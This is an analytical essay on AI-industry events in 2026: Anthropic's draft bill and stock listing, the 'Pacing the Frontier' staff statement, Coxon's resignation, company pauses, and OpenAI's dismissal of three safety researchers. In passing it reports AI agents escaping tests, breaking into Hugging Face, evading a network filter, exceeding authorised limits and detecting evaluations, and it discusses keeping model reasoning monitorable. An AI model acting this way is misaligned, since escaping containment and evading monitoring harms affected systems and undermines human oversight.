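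Mrinank Sharma had resigned two weeks before the new policy came out. He led Anthropic's safeguards research team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a letter published on 9 February, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026), he gave no specifics.

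Sharma did not say he was resigning over a rushed product, though many readers took the letter as a protest against one because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 days earlier. He also did not mention the coming change to the policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company, and he planned to study poetry. He made no demands of Anthropic, but his resignation shows that someone in charge of safety research felt the pressure even at a company run by people who shared his concerns.

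Sharma's work is also a small piece of evidence for the founders' theory. Ethan Perez, a colleague who leads safety research, said it had been critical in helping "us and other AI labs" become much safer (quoted in Elliott, *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*). However, Perez was paying tribute to a departing colleague and did not say which companies had used the work.

### The draft federal bill

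In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular checks by outside evaluators. Critics objected mostly to the draft's rules for stopping a dangerous model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other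 federal agency could halt a model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Wiblin explained that an order would be hard to obtain. The government would have to show how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again. He doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly count as imminent. The draft also included a clause taking away states' power to halt a model, but a drafting error left the clause without effect.

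Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes two experts who disagreed about how bad the bill was. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had analysed the Pentagon contracts, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered. But Bullock found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of the House of Representatives had introduced that summer, chiefly because the draft gave regulators little power to write rules or shut a model down in an emergency. He thought the draft's provisions on evaluators' access were better.

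Anthropic's position on state laws had also shifted. In May 2025 it lobbied Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). In June 2026 it said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The company can argue that its draft is consistent with this because the draft would create the federal law. That defence depends on the law being strong, which its critics dispute.

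Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, published a defence of the company's draft bill on 18 October. Zvi reproduces it at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the damage threshold came from existing California law and that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. It had been in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that in June the government used export controls to force the company to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

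Fear of a hostile administration is a good reason to involve a judge, but not to let only the Commerce Department bring a case. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic might also decline to act against a favoured rival. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general go to the same court, which would keep the judge and allow cases the administration declined to bring.

Zvi also objected that the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have fallen far below the threshold. That is true of the power to halt a model, but Cimino said the draft would also require companies to report when a model breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems, and would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Zvi accepted that the court's power over internal use was a big improvement on earlier proposals.

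Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The California senator Scott Wiener had criticized the bill for doing too little for public safety, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had said it could harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but attributed the problem to communication.

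So far Anthropic has conceded little. Within days of the leak it promised changes, but the ones it described on state laws would only let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether companies are able to shut a model down, not order a halt. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to object, and complained that the private lobbying had made it very hard for them to do so earlier. It is unknown whether many objected.

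### The stock market listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The listing, the largest on record, raised $81.3 billion from the public, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion from private investors, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The listing left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, The Irish Times reported, enough to cover more than three years of computing bills at the coming year's rate. Its accounts make its finances look worse than they are. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements as Anthropic became more valuable. The company no longer makes its 2023 promise to keep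 enough money to survive a pause, though it now has that much.

A pause would still hurt Anthropic in ways that cash can't fix, such as losing customers to a rival. The listing adds another pressure, because the share price now reflects investors' opinion of the company's plans every day. Employees and early investors will be able to sell their shares in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports, and delaying a model just before one of those dates could cost many of them a lot of money.

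On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, this pledge is stronger than the company's policy, because he made no exception for careless competitors. It fits his call in September for the whole industry to slow down. But a speech is easier to set aside than a written policy, and Anthropic had rewritten its policy nine months earlier. Adding the pledge to the policy would be better evidence that he meant it literally.

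About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of its Wall Street debut, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers took part in one rally, where Daniel Kokotajlo warned against letting AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that members of Stop AI blocked the entrance at a second rally and police arrested four of them. Investors seem to have paid little attention, since the shares rose 17% while the wider market fell.

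### Another racer or a better example

Anthropic's critics think its founders made the race worse by leaving OpenAI. There is now one more company at the frontier, and its success has given OpenAI a reason to cut prices and release models faster. They also blame this competition for the abandoned promise to pause and for a draft law that would make it hard for anyone else to impose a pause.

Anthropic's defenders answer that other companies would have built dangerous models anyway, and that if Anthropic had paused alone, whichever of them cared least about safety would have taken the lead. They also say that rivals have copied Anthropic's safety measures. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons, and that laws in California, New York and the European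 Union require companies to publish such frameworks.

The timing fits this claim, but the frameworks also had other causes. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic credits the idea to a project by the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, and the British government was asking all the leading companies for such policies that autumn. Rivals might therefore have written them without Anthropic's example. Rivals also influenced Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic added its condition on competitors ten months later.

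The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues quantifies the critics' worry. With µ = 1, maximum enmity and no information about anyone's capability, a third company raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Suppose the model also had the newcomer give every company a technique that adds 10 percentage points of safety without slowing it down. Each company would then cut its other precautions by the same 10 points, because it was already taking as much risk as it thought worthwhile to win, and the chance of disaster would stay at 67%.

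Real companies don't adjust their precautions so exactly, and some would accept the extra safety. But the example suggests that cheap safety techniques help most when something stops companies from using the benefit to go faster. A law can do that, and so can staff who object when their company drops other precautions. Anthropic's influence on legislation may therefore matter more than the techniques other companies adopt from it, which would make the weaknesses in its draft bill more serious.

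Evidence about why rivals adopted the filters could help settle the dispute. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users, so a rival that adopted them because of Anthropic gave up more than one that only published a framework. Internal documents or testimony from OpenAI or Google could show whether their executives cited Anthropic's example, a fear of losing staff, or their own test results. The documents might also show that those companies moved launches earlier because of a new version of Claude, which would support the critics.

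It would be even stronger evidence against the critics' claim that competition now determines the company's safety decisions if Anthropic held back a finished model for months while a less careful rival caught up, since its policy no longer requires this. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, but that is weaker evidence because OpenAI was pausing too.

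## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the Coxon resignation

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development, but asked nothing of their employers. Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Both companies paused some of their work that summer, and OpenAI paused more in September. Most of the pauses followed accidents with the companies' own models, so pressure from researchers may not have caused them.

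### What the signatories wanted

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the short letter in full. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk AI would then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development.

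Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked to many of the signatories. He told Beatrice Nolan (2026), for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now. That option would require a neutral party to check that every company had slowed down and to hold them all to the same rules. Some experts suggested an arrangement like nuclear arms control, because many people in the industry fear that a pause by American companies alone would help China.

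Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Nolan reported that the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count had passed 1,290 by 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and Willison gives a figure of 1,324 a few days after publication.

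About 86% of those 1,324 people had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers must have gathered most of the names in private. Bloomberg had already reported that the statement was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Collecting names privately helps to recruit cautious people who will sign only once many others have. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

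Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. By the first evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn figures are unreliable. They also include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among technical staff was probably higher.

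The signatories included much of the industry's scientific leadership. Dario Amodei signed with several of his Anthropic co-founders. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's AI company.

People signed for very different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently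 want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The 1,324 signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that they would agree on when to slow down.

### Why the companies endorsed it

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost at once. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the need for such tools. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. That involvement makes it hard to count the petition as pressure on OpenAI.

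The endorsements required almost no sacrifice from the companies. Neither had to delay a model or say what would make a slowdown necessary. Any future limits would apply to rivals too, and the government might never create them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports that critics suspect OpenAI and Anthropic of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that protects them from smaller competitors.

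The same features make the request a sensible answer to competition. In the earlier example, a delay that cost a company $5 billion if it acted alone might cost less than $0.4 billion if its rivals delayed too. But no company would agree to this unless it could tell whether the others were also delaying. A joint delay would be more believable if companies could check each other's training. A government could make the delay binding and deal with the antitrust problems that Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed.

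Each company could also learn something about its rivals from the list of signatories. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI had asked their leaders to resist the Pentagon, but the names of ordinary staff revealed little about what those leaders would do. This time, the people who run research at several companies signed. An executive at Anthropic could see that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted the option to slow down, but could not tell whether he would use it.

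Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the text was too soft. In a complaint quoted by Mowshowitz, he said a reader might take "address emerging risks" to mean agents that break out of tests, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought the organisers had chosen it deliberately, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatories. He is probably right, since Sawyer might not have signed a statement about extinction. But a government that wants to do very little can accept a vague request without changing its plans.

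Hundreds of OpenAI employees may have petitioned for an actual slowdown, and not only for the means to have one. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in the autumn said that nearly 400 of its employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown of advanced AI development.

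Alternatively, the three may have been loosely describing "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI employees made up 29% of those who signed on the first day. If their share stayed the same as the total rose to 1,324, about 385 of them signed, which is close to "nearly 400". Either way, OpenAI didn't announce a general slowdown in response.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old Briton who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities.

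Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives were more frightened in private than in public. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

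Coxon made no specific demand of Anthropic. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he was hopeful about agreements between American companies to pace AI development, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought doing so might require a measure as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down.

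His evidence was mostly about what people at the companies believed. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring.

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee,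 the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building.

These replies are in some ways better evidence than the resignation. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and he was describing the state of his own team's work. But neither he nor Marks gave outsiders a way to check the estimates, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

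Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, doubted the forecasts. He thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he took cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously. He expected AI to speed up AI research by less than its developers think, because people still have to make many of the decisions and models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning. He also thought that working at these companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgment. That is a fair warning about Marks's remark, since a company founded by people worried about AI will tend to hire and promote others who share that worry, but those people have also seen models that Lambert has not.

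Coxon's post had drawn more than 115 million views by the next day and more than 170 million a week later. He appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and politicians cited him. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the message was familiar. William Saunders and Mrinank Sharma had also resigned with warnings, and far fewer people noticed.

Lambert's explanation is that the public had become much more willing to listen. People had read all summer about out-of-control agents and AI systems solving hard mathematical problems. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive article with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and a long interview with Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert saw this as opportunistic use of the media but not a political conspiracy, and he defended Coxon's good faith.

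Coxon's finances made him more believable at first. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Fortune (2026) argued that this protected him from the charge of profiting from the company he criticised. But he still owned OpenAI shares. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he called them "blood money" at Stanford University in November and said he was keeping them, but promised a few days later to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

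### Whether worried researchers should quit or stay

Stanciuc presents Coxon and Hubinger as responding differently to the same problem. Both think AI could kill everyone, and both know that if their company stops alone, others will continue. Hubinger considered this a good enough reason to keep working there, but Coxon disagreed and resigned.

The best case for quitting begins with the fact that staff at every frontier company can tell themselves someone less careful would do the work anyway. If they all accept this excuse, the race continues, with each of them believing that their own company is the responsible one. Coxon argued that anyone who joins the race to make it safer should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available. His work on pretraining also added directly to the danger he feared, because better pretraining makes models more capable.

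Mowshowitz had made a similar argument in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He thought that a few hundred to a few thousand people were directly advancing the most dangerous capabilities, and that nobody who shared his fears should be one of them. He was particularly sceptical of people who take such jobs to gain influence for later, because he expected the company to change them before they could use that influence.

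The best case for staying is that somebody has to study the most capable models before release, and outsiders seldom have the access. If everyone who is frightened leaves, their calmer colleagues will run the tests and decide what the results mean. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help specify how its Claude models should behave, argued with some uncertainty that working there might be the most useful thing he could do. He also supported restraint in developing more capable AI and later signed "Pacing the Frontier", so a person can work at a frontier company and still campaign for it to slow down.

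Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between Coxon's job and Hubinger's. Coxon trained models and Hubinger tries to make them safe, so both could have been right about their own jobs. Mowshowitz accepted in 2024 that someone worried about AI could reasonably take a safety job at a company that did genuine safety work, provided they were ready to quit as soon as it asked them to do something harmful.

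It is hard to judge whether to stay in a safety job at a company that is not on track to make its models safe, which is how Hubinger describes Anthropic. His research might still prevent a disaster, but it might also make dangerous models just reliable enough to sell, or it might reassure executives who would otherwise have stopped. Staying is much harder to defend if the safety team's findings never delay or change a release.

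One resignation directly slows a company's work very little. If a researcher speeds up his company's progress by 0.5% and the company needs six months to replace him, his departure delays the company by about one day. If 20 such researchers left together, the delay would be nearly three weeks, and probably longer because the company could not replace them all at once. Coxon's resignation mattered because people heard about it. It got 170 million views, and later resignations may get far fewer.

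### Which pauses came before the resignation

If Coxon's resignation made the companies more careful, their precautions should have come after 8 September. Several came before it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Best-documented trigger | After Coxon resigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations | agents getting out of tests | no |
| 28 to 29 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" | the staff statement | no |
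| August, announced on the 18th | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | the Hugging Face break-in | no |
| 12 September | Amodei promised embedded evaluators, and Altman then promised to match him | none clearly documented | yes, by four days |
| by 25 September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | further incidents with agents | yes |
| 28 September | the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | internal safety tests | yes |

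Anthropic's halt came before both the public staff statement and Coxon's resignation. The company said in a post at the end of August that it had also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. PBS reported that both companies had said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. That delay was over by the time Coxon resigned, and that same day OpenAI told reporters it was training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model.

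Politicians were already alarmed too. On 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Some of the political pressure that people later associated with Coxon would therefore have existed without him.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing access inside a company, and then coordinate with each other on the pace of progress. He also called for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

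Amodei's essay is the most plausible effect of Coxon's resignation. It appeared four days later, while the public was still asking why Anthropic was building something its own staff feared. But Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a pause, and Amodei had signed the staff statement in July. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had called for voluntary steps to slow down. Amodei could easily have been working on the essay already. Coxon may have affected when it appeared, or persuaded Amodei to include a firm promise, but no public document or testimony confirms either.

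OpenAI's late September pause has a clearer explanation. Two news agencies described it as a reaction to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, although they disagree about which incidents led to it. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

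Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release probably cost more than any other measure in the table, because OpenAI had a new product nearly ready to sell and was losing money.

### What researchers may still have changed

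Publicity from researchers plausibly helped produce the promises about evaluators. Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him had told the public that the companies could not yet control what they were building, which made it harder for executives to ask people simply to trust their internal checks. Evaluators learn a company's secrets and may report embarrassing results, but accepting them is still much less of a burden than a delay, unless they can stop a release.

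The July statement probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. Before it, a chief executive who raised the idea risked sounding weak to investors and staff who wanted to work at the frontier. Afterwards, he could point to senior scientists at rival companies who had said much the same. This may be why Altman and Amodei could both call for pacing in September without an obvious revolt among their staff or investors.

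Researchers may have had their largest effect through their ordinary work. Somebody at OpenAI had to test GPT-6.1 Astra, recognise that the results were bad and convince executives that they mattered. If the executives were hard to convince, then arguing from inside the company won a costly concession, which would strengthen the case for staying rather than resigning.

But no public account describes such an argument. OpenAI's executives could have made the same decision without pressure from staff, because releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been reckless only two months after the Hugging Face attack. A failure in a customer's systems could have cost the company more than the delay. OpenAI might also have held the model back partly because it was commercially disappointing. Minutes of the decision, or testimony from the people who ran the tests, would help distinguish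 between these explanations.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, but he also said Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If those concerns did cause the delay, a company can delay a model even while its chief executive rejects the campaign for pacing, so delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence that the campaign worked.

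### Meta, Nvidia and the White House

Zuckerberg did not join the call for pacing, although his chief scientist, his vice president of AI research and at least 60 other Meta employees had signed the July statement. The Straits Times also names Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, among those who wanted to continue at full speed. Nvidia sells the chips used to train most frontier models, so an industry-wide slowdown could reduce its sales. The AI companies' researchers also have no leverage over Nvidia, because they work for its customers.

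"Pacing the Frontier" was aimed at the White House, which offered little. In late September President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The code covered internal controls and outside auditors, but companies could ignore it without legal consequences, and it set no limit on the pace of development. Around the same time, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

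The government did take one step towards international cooperation. Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on continuing talks about superintelligence. These talks could eventually lead to the tools that the signatories wanted. The talks had probably been in preparation for some time, and neither government said it was responding to the staff statement.

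Trump also had financial reasons to avoid a slowdown. By July, about 40% of the US stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that when Huang resigned in November for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI development, the market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him. A government that reacts this strongly to a fall in AI shares is unlikely to order AI companies to slow down because some of their employees are worried.

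### Where the promises stood in December

OpenAI had kept its promise on evaluators at least in part. In October the three dismissed researchers said they feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with independent auditors. OpenAI did not do so straight away. By 19 November it had announced what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*), and in early December he described them as "at least some form of" the original idea (*AI #197*). His wording suggests that the evaluators had less access than he had hoped for. The arrangement was also too new to show whether OpenAI would act on an unwelcome finding.

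Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. In early December, Amodei published a second part of his essay, which set out five things he wanted from AI legislation and listed steps the company had already taken towards them on its own. It is not clear how much access outside evaluators had gained by then, or whether they could delay a model.

The pauses did not keep new models off the market for long. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, its customers waited about three to seven weeks for a replacement. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The new release suggests that it had resumed, although it could have trained GPT-6.2 Astra before the pause.

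A delay of three to seven weeks may still have cost OpenAI revenue. Its annualized revenue reportedly did not grow between October and the end of November. The delay could be one reason, but price cuts and competition from Anthropic could explain it just as well. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for pacing.

The companies made some progress on how to measure the pace of development. In late November OpenAI published its models' perplexity after pretraining, asked other companies to do the same and proposed the measure as a basis for pacing. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so better models have lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies could in principle agree to limit how much they lower their models' perplexity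 each year.

For such a limit to work, the companies would need to test their models on the same text and let somebody check the results, since each would gain by reporting slow progress. Perplexity after pretraining also doesn't measure improvements from later stages, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its agents much more capable.

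By early December, no agreement between the companies to limit the pace of development had become public. They could cooperate on other dangers, though. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies had just joined the US government in urging everyone to adopt new forms of encryption, after recent advances threatened the old ones. Changing encryption costs money, but it doesn't put a company behind its rivals in building more capable AI.

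By then Coxon had lost any faith he had in voluntary restraint. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its headquarters and said that only political action would slow the companies down. He now demanded that Anthropic refuse to let AI systems develop their own successors, which it has not promised to do, and accused it of planning to let them start as early as 2027.

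## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026, legal protection and union plans

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety department. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang had signed the July statement on pacing AI development. All three had urged OpenAI to be more careful. OpenAI denies that this was why it dismissed them, but colleagues who want to object now have to consider how to protect their own jobs. US law protects few conversations with outside safety groups, and some employees of AI companies have begun planning to protect one another by organising.

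### What the three had been doing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this record. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The fullest account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article.

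In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing a research direction that could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid it. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal OpenAI channel used by about two dozen colleagues, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

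The proposal could have been expensive for OpenAI to adopt alone, so Balesni and his colleagues wanted companies to make the commitment together.

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Greenblatt was then examining some of OpenAI's internal records while campaigning against a design that the company might want to use, which probably made any private conversation with him look more suspicious.

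### The leak investigation

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. Within weeks OpenAI told employees that it was looking for the source. Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

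The reasons are in dispute. The three say they never received a written explanation, and each reports hearing something different.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | how he communicated with METR | talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | speaking too much to outside safety groups | he never shared company secrets |
| Wang | repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had not removed access she no longer needed, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

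OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled.

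The three researchers deny leaking to The Information or giving confidential material to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but the deletions also destroyed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commentators outside the company sided with the researchers. He pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, which made the company look worse. Zvi thought this might have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals, though he accepted that an employer can have good legal reasons to say little. Understanding AI's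 *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* argues that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, which makes OpenAI's denial weak evidence.

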